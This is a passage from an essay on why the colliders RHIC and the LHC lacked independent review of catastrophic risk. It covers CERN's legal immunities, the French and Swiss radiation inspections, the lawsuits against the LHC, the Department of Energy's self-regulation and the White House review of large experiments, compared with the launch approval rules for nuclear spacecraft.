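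A second defense is that Kent counts the harm of a catastrophe but ignores the benefits of the research. Kent concedes that basic physics has value and might one day lead to discoveries that save far more lives than a minute risk endangers. But anyone who argues that a risk is worth taking admits that it exists, and neither laboratory made that argument to the public. Particle physicists are also badly placed to weigh the benefits of their field against its dangers.

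They can also say that a limit of 10^-15 a year is utopian and would stop much of what people do. Kent thinks it is too early to worry about this without specific examples. He believes more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have tightened the bounds for RHIC a great deal. He accepts that stricter rules might delay or prevent some interesting experiments.

Another argument is that physicists live on Earth too and would hardly gamble with their own lives. Johnson answers with the case of Mike Mullane, a space-shuttle astronaut who stayed on the upper deck to watch the fire of re-entry when he should have been in his seat by the escape hatch. His crewmates shared the danger, but only he got the view. Someone who bears a small part of a risk and enjoys a large part of the benefit may honestly judge it worthwhile when the others would not. Physicists' own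 habits are also not a good guide to what the public would accept. At the Trinity test, Robert Serber looked straight at the explosion with no eye protection.

The hardest reply to answer is that there may be too few disinterested experts. In 1999 a determined director could have found astronomers, statisticians and theorists with no stake in RHIC. The LHC involves so much of the profession that a fully disinterested particle physicist may not exist. Johnson accepts this and proposes that judges examine the assessors instead of the physics. A judge can ask whether a safety argument depends on untested theory, whether the assessors have made mistakes before, how hard they looked for dangers and what they stood to gain. These questions require no training in physics, and the RHIC reports would have given a judge plenty to examine. But the answers can show only how far to trust an assurance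 of safety, not whether a collider is safe. With an experiment like the LHC, a judge would find conflicts of interest almost everywhere and would still have to decide how much they mattered.

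## No regulator with authority over CERN or the American national laboratories

Judges can question a laboratory's experts only if somebody can bring the laboratory to court, which is close to impossible with CERN. No outside agency has the legal authority to order CERN to submit to a review of catastrophic risk, either. This lack of authority is the second explanation for the lack of independent review. The explanation fits Brookhaven less well, because the US government owned the laboratory and paid for RHIC, and Congress could have put it under any reviewer it liked.

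### CERN's immunities

Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). It forbids the director general and the staff to take instructions from any government, and forbids the member states to try to influence them. It leaves the details of CERN's legal protection to separate agreements with each state.

CERN's agreements with its two host countries matter most. The Swiss government agreed that no Swiss official may enter CERN's grounds or buildings without the director general's consent (Conseil fédéral suisse, 1955). CERN's archives are also inviolable, and CERN is immune from every form of legal action unless its Council waives the immunity. Switzerland bears no international liability for what CERN does on Swiss soil. France, where most of the LHC's tunnel now lies, accepted similar terms in 1965,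 when the site was about to spread across the border, and revised them in 1972. According to *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (Taittinger, 1972), a report to the French Senate, inviolability in France covers CERN's premises, its fenced land and its underground installations.

CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) gave CERN comparable protection in the other member states that ratified it. The exceptions are narrow, and none covers a person who thinks the collider itself is dangerous. Someone injured by a CERN vehicle can sue in the ordinary courts, and someone CERN sues can bring a counterclaim. In a fire or similar disaster, officials may enter CERN's premises without waiting for consent.

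The protocol also requires the director general to lift a staff member's immunity if it would obstruct justice and can be lifted without defeating its purpose. The Council may waive CERN's own immunity but is not required to. According to the summary of *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*, a Swiss case about a contract, international organizations generally think that waiving their immunity would, with rare exceptions, conflict with their independence.

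The protocol requires CERN, in return for immunity, to offer another fair, impartial and binding way to settle disputes, including disputes over damage it causes. Someone who feared the LHC could therefore have tried demanding arbitration. Johnson found in 2009 that apparently nobody had, and he thought doing so might well be pointless because CERN controls the form of the arbitration. CERN could also have replied that no damage had yet occurred.

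The host governments are in a stronger position than any private person. Both host-state agreements preserve the state's right to take precautions for its own security, and both require CERN to help avoid any harm to that security. Under the Swiss agreement, the government must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow and agree with it on the necessary measures. If the two sides disagree about how to apply the agreement, either can take the dispute to a three-member tribunal. Switzerland can end the agreement on two years' notice if talks about revising it fail.

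A machine that might destroy the Earth would threaten Swiss and French security, however "security" is interpreted, so the two governments had a legal basis for asking CERN to accept an outside review of the LHC. Neither is known to have used it for that purpose.

### What the member states could have done

The CERN Council governs the organization, so it can act without a waiver or a court. Each member state sends up to two delegates and has one vote. The Council approves research programs, adopts the budget, and can appoint or dismiss the director general.

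CERN had twenty member states when the LHC started. Starting a new program, or changing the definition of an existing one, required approval from two-thirds of all members, or fourteen votes. Adopting the budget required two-thirds of the states present and voting. In principle, seven governments could have refused to fund the collider until they had a safety review they trusted.

They could also have taken the milder step of establishing a permanent panel on catastrophic risk, choosing its members from outside particle physics and requiring CERN's managers to answer it. The convention requires the Council to set up a Scientific Policy Committee and a Finance Committee, and allows it to create "such other subordinate bodies as may be necessary for the purposes of the Organization". The Council sets each body's mandate by a two-thirds vote, so fourteen governments could have created the panel.

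A panel of that kind would have been more independent than the three in-house panels, though not perfectly independent. The ministers picking its members answer to voters, who get nothing from the collider except its risk and cost. But their governments had also paid for the LHC and wanted results from it. Physicists would have had a voice in the choice too, since one of a country's two delegates usually represents its government and the other its scientists. The panel would probably have advised the Council rather than given orders, because the convention leaves decisions on programs to the Council. The founders of an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, which some people have proposed, could set up the same kind of panel.

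### The radiation inspectors

Despite its immunity, CERN has accepted outside involvement in managing its ordinary hazards. Particle beams produce radiation and make nearby equipment radioactive. CERN signed radiation-protection agreements with France in 1972 and Switzerland in 1993, and a further agreement with France in 2000 on the safety of the LHC and the smaller accelerator that feeds it.

*Licensing procedure for LHC* (Roy, 2007), a set of slides by a member of CERN's accelerator safety unit, shows what the last of these involved. CERN wrote an 832-page safety report and 135 pages of operating rules. The French nuclear regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), passed CERN's documents to a state institute for radiation and nuclear safety, which spent over two years on them. The institute's experts met CERN's, and the two sides exchanged some 300 pages of questions, requests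 and answers. The institute then presented its findings to the regulator at a meeting where CERN could contest them. The institute made no formal recommendations, which Roy calls a first.

The safety report had chapters on worst-case scenarios, nuclear risks, waste and the effects of normal operation. Nothing in its outline suggests that it discussed black holes or strangelets. CERN gave those questions to an in-house panel in 2007, the year of Roy's slides. By contrast, people whom CERN did not choose had just spent two years examining the same machine's radiation risks.

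Roy stressed that CERN was not one of France's licensed nuclear installations and that it dealt with the French authorities as an equal partner, although he admitted that the wording of the agreement contradicts this. He concluded that an intergovernmental organization should never waive its rights, "for example by agreeing to abide by a national licensing scheme".

Separate French and Swiss rules were awkward for a tunnel that crosses the border. In September 2010 CERN asked its Council to approve a single agreement with both countries (CERN 2010), and the three parties signed it in November. ASN's *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010) described it as the first common legal basis for the two countries' control of CERN. The agreement covers existing and future installations and came into force on 16 September 2011, according to ASN's *Protection against ionising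 radiation and the safety of CERN's facilities* (2011).

Because CERN has immunity, the agreement replaces the license with a certificate. CERN writes its own safety rules, and the French and Swiss authorities then certify that the rules protect people as well as national law would, taking CERN's operating needs into account. They also approve CERN's methods for estimating the radiation its staff and neighbors receive.

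The three parties meet at least twice a year. Inspectors visit on dates agreed with CERN, may bring their own experts, and send a letter afterward. CERN must respond to any request they make and report significant incidents immediately. The two states keep the right to ask CERN to suspend operation of its facilities in the interest of their security. If the parties cannot settle a dispute amicably, even with the help of the Council or its president, it goes to an arbitrator.

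This arrangement is still in use. CERN reports that the authorities endorsed its models of radiological impact in April 2023 and keep their own monitoring devices on the site.

The radiation inspectors largely meet the four tests applied earlier to the collider panels. Governments appoint them, they gain nothing from the physics, and their role is permanent. Their power to stop a machine is limited, since the agreement provides only for requesting a suspension, but none of the collider panels had even that power. CERN accepted all this without giving up its immunity. The Council needed a two-thirds majority of the member states to approve the agreement, and the same majority could have created a panel on catastrophic risk.

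### Why the inspectors stop at radiation

The 2010 agreement does not clearly exclude exotic dangers. It applies to facilities where ionizing radiation is in use, which includes the LHC, and it defines safety as everything done to make them free of risk in normal operation and to avoid accidents. A disaster caused by a black hole would surely count as an accident. But the documents and methods it describes in any detail concern radiation, radioactive material and waste. An inspector could perhaps have asked about strangelets, but no one was responsible for doing so.

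The reasons are probably practical. The authorities certify CERN's rules by comparing them with national law, which is based on European directives and international standards on radiation dose. No country has a legal limit on the probability that an experiment will destroy the Earth, and Kent had to adapt his limit from a British standard for nuclear waste. An inspector would have had to invent a limit, which is a political decision that radiation agencies have no mandate to make.

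The authorities had experts on radiation but none on the growth of black holes. They could have hired some, as they do for other technical questions, but someone would first have had to decide that the question was worth paying for.

The host states also have a particular reason to act on radiation, because any leak would reach French and Swiss residents first and the two countries have to take CERN's radioactive waste. A strangelet would kill people everywhere, so the French and Swiss governments had no more reason than any other to pay for reviewing that risk.

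Switzerland has since gone further in a different field, construction planning. SEFRI's *Ordonnance concernant la procédure d'approbation des plans des constructions et installations* (2025), an explanatory report from the Swiss research ministry, describes a new procedure for large CERN construction projects on Swiss territory. CERN must justify the need for a project and list its environmental effects. The plans go on public display for thirty days, during which residents can object. A federal authority then approves or rejects them. Opponents can appeal to the Federal Administrative Court and then to the country's highest court. The government intended the procedure to take effect in 2026.

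It concerns land, buildings and the environment, and leaves radiation to the 2010 agreement. It is unclear whether anyone could use it to object to an experiment as a catastrophic risk. But it would let residents challenge the Swiss part of CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider in court without suing CERN, because they would be appealing against a Swiss government decision.

### The lawsuits against the LHC

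None of this was available to the private citizens who tried to stop the LHC in 2008. The most direct attempt was a suit against CERN in Zurich, which the court dismissed because of CERN's immunity.

Other opponents asked the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg for an emergency order to halt the start-up. The case file lists Austria, a CERN member, as the respondent. Johnson reports that the court refused in a brief e-mail that gave no reasons. A court spokeswoman told the press that the applicants could still pursue their case, according to a news report quoted in a comment under Cuniberti (2008), *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*. The court never gave a judgment on whether the collider was safe.

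In Germany a plaintiff avoided the immunity problem by suing her own government to make it use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power. The lower courts turned her down, and in February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint. It held that the size of the alleged damage, even the destruction of the Earth, did not excuse her from explaining coherently how the experiments could cause it, and that general distrust of established physics was not enough. The judges feared that a lower standard would let anyone block any research by inventing a suitable warning. They engaged more with the physics than the other courts did, but they ruled on what the plaintiff had to show and did not assess the safety case.

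The American case is the best documented. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, the critic of RHIC, and a co-plaintiff sued CERN and several US agencies in Hawaii. The case depended on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. Judge Helen Gillmor therefore had to decide whether US involvement in the LHC was large enough to make it a major federal action.

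In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii concluded that the LHC was not a major federal action and that she had no jurisdiction. According to her order, the United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent, and an appeals court had once ruled that 10 percent was too little to make a project federal. American agencies had helped build 38 of about 1,890 superconducting magnets and two of the four detectors. The United States attended CERN Council meetings as an observer, without a vote. It was also going to help pay for running the collider, but under earlier rulings money not yet irrevocably committed did not count.

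The US government did put its view of the danger on record through a Department of Energy program manager, who declared the collider safe and attached CERN's own 2008 report. Judge Gillmor also accepted a brief from Wilczek, who had served on the RHIC panel, and from Glashow and Wilson, who had endorsed the RHIC safety papers in 1999. The government offered no assessment by anyone unconnected to the colliders or their safety reviews, and it never needed one because the case was decided on jurisdiction. Gillmor remarked that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and that it belonged in the political process.

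Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) prints the appeal ruling in full. Three judges held that Wagner had no standing to sue because a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. Even if it were one, the judges said, the destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to the US government's failure to write an environmental statement. CERN was not a party because the plaintiffs had never properly served it with the complaint.

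To have standing, a plaintiff must show that a threat is credible before a court will hear the evidence on whether it is credible. Courts need some such filter, for the reason the German judges gave, but it works badly when nearly everyone who could certify a threat as credible works in the field.

A better-prepared plaintiff might have got further. Cuniberti pointed out that Gillmor had ruled only on the limited powers of federal courts, which left open whether a state court could hear the case. Johnson argued in 2009 that CERN's immunities did not apply in the United States. He also thought that an Illinois court would have jurisdiction because CERN did enough business in the state, where the Fermilab laboratory was to process some of the LHC's data.

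The plaintiff would still have had to show that CERN was about to break a law. Johnson wrote that an injunction would be easy to get if a worldwide accelerator safety agency existed and the LHC violated its standards. No such agency existed, so a court would have had to forbid the experiment simply because it was unreasonably dangerous, which American courts rarely do before anyone has been hurt.

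He did find a precedent. In the 1940s, a railroad in the mountains of Kentucky sued to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, fearing a landslide onto the track. The trial judge refused to block the work because he thought a slide would kill someone only through an improbable coincidence. The appeals court reversed him, writing that a "court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Applied literally, that standard would have stopped the LHC, but the Kentucky judges were weighing a familiar danger, since mountains above mines had collapsed before. An order from Illinois would also have been very hard to enforce in Geneva.

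### Brookhaven and its owner

RHIC had no such protection. It stood on federal land at Brookhaven, a laboratory that the Department of Energy owned and a contractor ran. Brookhaven had no regulator outside the department because of decisions made in Washington.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the wartime bomb project to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission owned the reactors, weapons plants and laboratories, and decided for itself how safely to run them. Brookhaven opened under the commission in 1947. In 1954 Congress let private companies into nuclear power and made the commission their regulator, although it was also responsible for promoting the industry. By the early 1970s critics saw this as an obvious conflict of interest, and in 1974 Congress split the commission in two.

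The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of private nuclear plants. The laboratories and weapons plants went to a research agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The commission had no authority over the department's facilities, with a few exceptions such as certain demonstration reactors and storage sites for high-level waste. Congress had decided that a promoter of nuclear power should not judge the safety of private reactors, but it let the government continue to judge the safety of its own reactors. A university needed a license from the commission to run a small research reactor, while Brookhaven ran a much larger one under the department's rules.

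Federal nuclear law was written for reactors and nuclear materials rather than accelerators, and the states generally regulated privately owned accelerators. The Department of Energy had an internal order for its own accelerators, under which the laboratory assessed the hazards and department officials authorized operation to start. The decision stayed within the department except for certain large experiments, which the White House also reviewed.

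The Department of Energy could oversee its laboratories strictly when it chose to. In January 1997 Brookhaven reported that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, had leaked from its reactor's spent-fuel pool into the groundwater. That May the energy secretary, Federico Peña, dismissed the consortium of universities that had run the laboratory for fifty years. John Marburger became director under the new contractor. But in 1999 Marburger himself chose the reviewers who assessed whether RHIC could destroy the Earth.

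### The reform that failed

By then the department had proposed to give up regulating itself and was changing its mind.

Pressure for outside regulation of the Energy Department came from its weapons plants, where decades of secrecy had hidden serious contamination. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body whose recommendations the energy secretary must answer but may reject. The board covered defense facilities but not civilian laboratories such as Brookhaven. Hazel O'Leary, who became energy secretary in 1993, wanted to go further. In 1995 she appointed an advisory committee under John Ahearne, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Gerard Scannell, a former head of the federal workplace-safety agency. At the end of that year the committee recommended outside regulation of essentially all aspects of safety at the department's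 nuclear facilities.

In December 1996 O'Leary announced that the department would ask Congress to transfer nuclear safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in stages over about ten years. The commission was willing, but O'Leary left office the next month, and her successor, Peña, preferred to test the idea before asking for a law. The two agencies simulated outside regulation at three sites: Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemical plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and a fuel-storage basin at Savannah River in South Carolina.

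The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded from the trials that it could regulate Department of Energy facilities without much change to its rules, and it continued to favor taking over their regulation. The department, now under Bill Richardson, decided in 1999 that the trials had shown no gain in safety large enough to justify the cost and disruption. The agencies had also not agreed on basic matters, such as whether the department or its contractor should hold the license. Without the department's support, no bill to transfer regulation passed. In the early 2000s Congress reconsidered the transfer for the civilian science laboratories and had outside regulators inspect ten of them, including Brookhaven, but it never made the transfer.

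The reform depended on the department's willingness to give up its own power, which lasted about as long as one secretary's term. The trials may also have measured the wrong thing. They measured how much safer an outside regulator would make a few facilities over a short period, and at a well-run laboratory the improvement will usually be small. An outside regulator is most valuable when insiders have made a mistake they cannot see, and a short trial is unlikely to catch one.

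Regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not have settled the strangelet question, because the commission would have inspected Brookhaven for radiation, as French and Swiss inspectors did at CERN. But it would have been an outside agency with access to the site and a habit of asking questions, and Congress could have widened its mandate. The Department of Energy, under Bill Richardson, abandoned the plan in the same year that newspapers began covering RHIC.

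### What American courts could review

The courts left the decision on RHIC with the department too. Wagner sued in 1999 and 2000, and a court dismissed the case in 2001. A plaintiff in his position faces several obstacles. Under sovereign immunity, people can sue the US government only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence, but it provides only money, after the harm, and it excludes "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve weighing policy. The appeals court that rejected the bomb-test victims' claims in 1987 relied on this exclusion. Environmental impact law does allow a suit before any harm occurs, and RHIC, unlike the LHC, was plainly a federal project. But the agency writes the impact statement itself, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at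 the frontiers of science. A plaintiff who wins usually gets only a delay while the agency redoes its paperwork.

### How much the lack of a regulator explains

CERN's legal immunity is a good explanation for its lack of compulsory review. No court in the host countries and no national agency could impose one. A single member state could protest in the Council but could not overrule the others.

Immunity let CERN refuse an outside review, but it is a poor explanation for why CERN never arranged one voluntarily. The Council could have created a standing panel by a two-thirds vote, and CERN's managers could have asked an outside academy to name the reviewers in 1999, 2003 or 2007 without giving up any legal right. The radiation agreements show that CERN will accept ongoing examination by outsiders when its host states insist. Roy's slides suggest that managers might resist because an organization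 that guards its independence may see any outside examiner as the first step toward a licensing requirement.

For RHIC, this explanation nearly reverses cause and effect. Brookhaven had no outside regulator because Congress left the laboratories out of the 1974 reform and the Department of Energy backed away from the 1990s plan. Congress could have changed this with an ordinary law, and the energy secretary could have appointed independent reviewers without legislation.

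Although CERN was beyond the reach of any national regulator and Brookhaven belonged to a national government, the director or management picked the panel at both laboratories. If jurisdiction had been the main obstacle, Brookhaven would probably have had more outside review than CERN. It had slightly less, because CERN sent its 2008 report to a standing committee of external scientists. Two laboratories are too few to prove much, and each knew what the other had done. But the Department of Energy did not appoint an independent panel for RHIC, and no member state is known to have proposed one in the CERN Council, so it is unknown whether CERN would have used its immunity to keep one out.

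## White House review of large experiments since 1963

Since April 1963, American presidents have required federal agencies to notify the White House before any large experiment that might do lasting harm to the environment, and have kept the power to stop it. On paper, then, the Energy Department had to answer to the White House about RHIC, and the United States did have a form of review for dangerous experiments. The part of the procedure that covers nuclear power sources launched into space became a working institution, with panels, budgets and numerical limits on risk. It is much less clear what happened to the rest.

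### Kennedy's memorandum

President Kennedy set out the review procedure in *Large-Scale Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Adverse Environmental Effects* (1963), also called National Security Action Memorandum 235. He sent it to eleven officials, including the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then owned Brookhaven. The procedure applied to experiments that might have "significant or protracted effects" on the physical or biological environment, and to those that might lead people, at home or abroad, to allege such effects, even if the agency felt sure the allegations were unfounded.

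The head of the agency had to notify the president's science adviser early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel the experiment. The agency then had to write a detailed evaluation of the experiment's importance and its possible effects, direct or indirect. The science adviser checked that the agency had properly weighed the need for the experiment against the possible harm, and recommended a decision to the president. If the information seemed inadequate, the adviser could ask the agency for more studies or conduct an independent one. No experiment that might have significant or long-lasting harmful effects could go ahead without the president's approval.

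The national security adviser would decide case by case how to review experiments with major security implications, such as atmospheric nuclear tests. The government was to inform the public early and widely, but only after it had approved the experiment. If the harm might reach beyond the United States, the government could consult the National Academy of Sciences or international scientific bodies. The science adviser would recommend whether to consult them after talking to the State Department and the sponsoring agency.

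This procedure would have met some of the later complaints about the colliders. Early notice would have let laboratories assess the danger before spending the money, as Calogero wanted. But Kennedy did not set an agreed level of acceptable risk, which Kent wanted. The procedure's greatest weakness was that the review began only when the sponsoring agency reported its own experiment. The memorandum was also confidential, so an outsider who thought an agency had failed to report an experiment could not have cited it.

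Kennedy did not say what prompted the memorandum, but its timing and wording suggest that two projects were the most likely causes. One was Starfish Prime, a 1962 test in which the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific. According to the Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026), the test disrupted electrical systems in Hawaii and disabled several satellites. The other was Project West Ford, a plan to put hundreds of millions of hair-thin copper wires into orbit to reflect military radio signals. Astronomers in several countries protested that the wires would spoil their observations, but the sponsors insisted that they would not. A first attempt failed in 1961, and a second succeeded in May 1963, three weeks after the memorandum.

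West Ford fits the clause about unfounded allegations almost exactly. The Kennedy Library also kept a copy of the memorandum among its files on space activities. If Kennedy was mainly worried about another Starfish Prime, his procedure soon became less necessary, because the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August banned all but underground nuclear tests.

### The 1977 directive

In December 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, issued Presidential Directive 25, which replaced both Kennedy's memorandum and a separate one on nuclear launches. Brzezinski wrote that the purpose of the older rules, to let the president consider everything before a large experiment took place, "remains valid". *Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise* (Buenconsejo, Lal and colleagues, 2019) reprints the full text of the directive.

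The first eight of the directive's nine numbered paragraphs follow Kennedy's scheme closely. Agencies now report to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), who consults the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality. The director can still order an independent study. The directive also keeps the clause about allegations, but limits it to experiments that "could reasonably be expected" to provoke them.

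Carter did give up some of the president's control. Kennedy had reserved the decision on any experiment that might do significant or protracted harm. Under Carter's directive, the president decides only if the harm might be "particularly serious or protracted". If it might be merely serious, the head of the sponsoring department can approve the experiment. An experiment that might destroy the Earth would presumably still need the president's approval.

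The ninth paragraph of Carter's directive set up a separate procedure for launching nuclear systems. In August 2019 President Trump replaced that paragraph with *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, known as NSPM-20, and left the other eight unchanged. The White House evidently still considered those eight in force 42 years after Carter issued the directive.

### RHIC under the directive

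In July 1999 RHIC was a large experiment belonging to the Department of Energy, and Brzezinski had addressed the directive to the energy secretary, among others. The department would have denied that the collider might have major effects on the environment, but the clause about allegations made its opinion irrelevant. The letter in *Scientific American* and the *Sunday Times* story were domestic and foreign allegations of the kind the directive describes.

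A lawyer for the department would have had a weak case in replying that no reasonable official would have expected such far-fetched claims when the government approved RHIC. Hut and Rees had published their analysis of whether colliders could trigger vacuum decay back in 1983, and by late July 1999 the allegations were already in the newspapers.

Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, would then have had to notify Neal Lane, a physicist and the director of OSTP. The notice would have come late, since the machine was already built, but the first collisions were almost a year away and the government could still have postponed them. The department would also have had to give Lane an evaluation that covered the possible effects and argued that RHIC's physics was important enough to justify any remaining risk. The report by Marburger's four physicists could have supplied the part about effects,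 but it did not include that argument.

Lane could have accepted the report, commissioned an independent study or proposed consulting the National Academy of Sciences. RHIC's director would not have picked the reviewers for an academy study. If Lane had agreed that there was no credible danger, he could have concluded that the president did not need to approve the experiment. RHIC would probably have started on time in any of these cases.

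It is unclear whether anyone in Washington considered doing any of this. The review the public saw was Marburger's own. He became director of OSTP in 2001 and for more than seven years held the office to which agencies must report such experiments. RHIC was running throughout that time.

The directive would have been of little use against the LHC because it applies to agencies that propose to undertake an experiment. The LHC was CERN's experiment, though American agencies helped pay for it.

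Outside nuclear launches, the clearest candidate for the general procedure is a mission to bring rocks back from Mars, because the rocks might conceivably carry a living organism. Planners have cited the directive in discussing such a mission, but none has flown.

### Cassini in the same summer

In August 1999, while Marburger's panel was at work, NASA's Cassini probe flew past the Earth at a height of about 1,200 kilometres, using the Earth's gravity to speed up on its way to Saturn. NASA had launched it in 1997 with 33 kilograms of plutonium-238, whose heat supplied its electricity. If the probe had entered the atmosphere by mistake, it might have burned up and scattered plutonium around the world.

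NASA put the chance of such an accident during the flyby below one in a million and estimated that it might cause about 5,000 cancer deaths over the following decades, for an expected toll of less than 0.005 deaths. Before the launch, NASA had to publish an environmental impact statement, submit its safety analysis to a panel drawn from several agencies, and get approval from the White House, which came in the same month as the launch. Protesters sued to stop the launch and failed (Ambrose, 2019, *White House Overhauls Launch Approval Process for Nuclear Spacecraft*).

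Kent calculated that the better of the two published bounds for RHIC allowed up to 120 expected deaths, at least 24,000 times Cassini's figure. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because engineers can estimate how often spacecraft fail, while Kent's figure is only an upper limit. Cassini went to the White House because it carried plutonium, not because officials had compared the two risks and decided that Cassini's deserved more scrutiny.

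### Why the launch rules survived

Under the 1977 directive, 20 curies of the most toxic radioactive materials were enough to require presidential approval. A generator of the type NASA has used on its recent Mars rovers contains about 60,000 curies, and even a small heater with two grams of plutonium exceeded the limit. NASA could tell whether a mission needed approval from the amount of plutonium it carried, without judging whether the mission was dangerous or might provoke allegations. The directive's general paragraphs instead rely on the sponsoring agency to judge whether the procedure covers its own experiment, and an agency that thinks its experiment harmless has little reason to raise the matter.

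An early accident had also shown that launches posed a real danger. In April 1964 a Navy navigation satellite, Transit 5BN-3, failed to reach orbit. Its SNAP-9A generator, which held a little less than a kilogram of plutonium-238, burned up in the atmosphere as designed and released roughly 20,000 curies. Buenconsejo and colleagues report that the release posed no threat to health, but that engineers then redesigned the generators to survive re-entry. The new designs worked in two later accidents. After a failed launch in 1968, the government recovered two intact generators and reused the plutonium. Another came back with Apollo 13's lunar module in 1970 and still lies on the floor of the Pacific, with no sign of a leak. Reviewers therefore had real failures to study and a design change that resulted from them.

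Launches also recurred, and each required several agencies to work together even without a review. NASA ran the missions, the Energy Department supplied the plutonium, and the Defense Department controlled the launch range. Brookhaven, by contrast, could run RHIC without involving any department other than Energy. The launch review became so routine that NASA's *Coordinate Nuclear Launch Safety Approval (NLSA) Process* (2006), a 24-page work instruction, set it out with a flowchart.

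Buenconsejo and colleagues note that White House involvement also gives the agencies "political top cover", which was useful when opponents had sued over three missions. But the approval process took an average of six years or more and, together with emergency planning, cost about $40 million per mission. An OSTP official complained to Ambrose that without an official limit on risk, analysts would "analyze and analyze until you run out of time".

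Under one of the limits in NSPM-20, the chance of an accident that exposes any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation (five times the annual limit for radiation workers) should be no more than one in 100,000. Kent wanted this kind of agreed threshold. The RHIC panel's weakest revised bound was also about one in 100,000, but there was no official limit to compare it with.

### How independent the reviewers are

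A White House review of RHIC would have been more independent than Marburger's panel, because the director of OSTP gains nothing directly from gold collisions and can recommend that the president cancel an experiment. But the president appoints both that director and the energy secretary, and asks Congress for the laboratories' money. A White House that has backed a large project for years also has an interest in continuing it.

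The agencies found it hard to accept even their own government's regulators in the launch reviews. In 1972 David Gabriel, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission's division for space nuclear systems, recommended removing the commission's regulatory staff from the reviews. He argued that the interagency panel already covered the same questions, and he worried that the regulators might appear to approve radiation exposures above their own licensing standards. The commissioners kept the regulators but barred them from reviewing defense missions and from weighing risks against benefits. The regulators stopped taking part in the reviews in 1975, when the commission split in two.

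Congress's watchdog, the General Accounting Office, recommended in December 1977 that the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluate launches independently. Carter's directive, issued a week later, allowed the commission to take part only as an observer. In *Recommended Agency Plan for Nuclear Safety Evaluations of Future Space Programs* (1978), Minogue, a senior official at the commission, preferred that role to full membership and warned that some panel members had direct interests in developing or using space nuclear systems. As an observer, the commission could question the panel and then send its own report to the White House.

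The panel later gained a member from the Environmental Protection Agency, which flew no missions. The agencies were mixed partly so that at least one coordinator would have no stake in the result. The panel could also commission its own analysis instead of relying on the Energy Department's. For many years, Lockheed Martin or one of its predecessors was that department's contractor for the safety reports. The work later moved to Sandia National Laboratories, partly because Lockheed Martin wanted to propose missions of its own.

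The White House has never refused a launch. That might mean the reviews are a formality, or that agencies fix problems before they ask for approval. Buenconsejo and colleagues find some evidence for both. They report that risk analysis can lead to changes in a spacecraft or its rocket, but they call presidential approval a "functional formality" because OSTP has had little time to study the material and has added no analysis. Almost all their interviewees came from the agencies, laboratories and companies involved in nuclear launches or their regulation, and none came from the groups that had opposed the launches. The study is therefore a better guide to what the reviews cost than to whether outsiders should trust them.

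NSPM-20 made the panel permanent, which the collider critics would have welcomed, but weakened it in other ways. Before 2019, a new panel met for each mission, did its own analysis and advised the White House. NASA's administrator set up the standing board that replaced these panels, and it reports to the head of the agency that wants to launch. The board can point out gaps in the safety analysis but, unlike the earlier panels, isn't responsible for doing its own.

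Fewer launches now need White House approval. The president or the director of OSTP must approve a mission if it has at least a one-in-a-million chance of exposing someone to more than 25 rem of radiation, or if its reactor uses highly enriched uranium. The sponsoring agency decides on other government missions, though it must consult the board about the more hazardous ones.

This will matter more as agencies start launching reactors. In April 2026 the government announced the National Initiative for American Space Nuclear Power, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative*. The White House (2026) told NASA to have a reactor for the Moon ready for launch by 2030, and told agencies to look for "efficiencies" in safety analysis and launch approval. NASA has asked designers of lunar reactors to use uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, mainly to limit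 the spread of material for weapons. NASA's own administrator will be able to approve the launch unless the safety analysis finds an unusually high risk.

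## Very low perceived probabilities

The White House reviewed the Cassini launch even though NASA put the chance of an accident during the flyby below one in a million. With the colliders, a small probability became the reason not to seek outside review. Physicists judged the danger negligible, and the laboratory told the public that it was zero, which implied that an outside reviewer would have nothing to examine.

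The low probability came from the laboratory's own safety argument, which a review would have checked. Anyone who says the review is unnecessary because the probability is so low has therefore already assumed that the argument is right. Whether that assumption was worth testing depends on how good the argument was and how much a review would have cost.

### From "very small" to "zero"

CERN's instruction to call the probability of disaster zero became public in May 2007, sixteen months before the LHC started. Jos Engelen explained it to Elizabeth Kolbert of the *New Yorker*. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* quotes him as saying that quantum mechanics gives a pen on a table a tiny chance of falling through it, though nobody has ever seen this happen. He started to say what follows if a physicist casually tells the public that the chance is very small but not zero,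 then shrugged instead of finishing the sentence. The next year Nima Arkani-Hamed, a particle physicist in Princeton, told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability the LHC might make dragons that would eat us.

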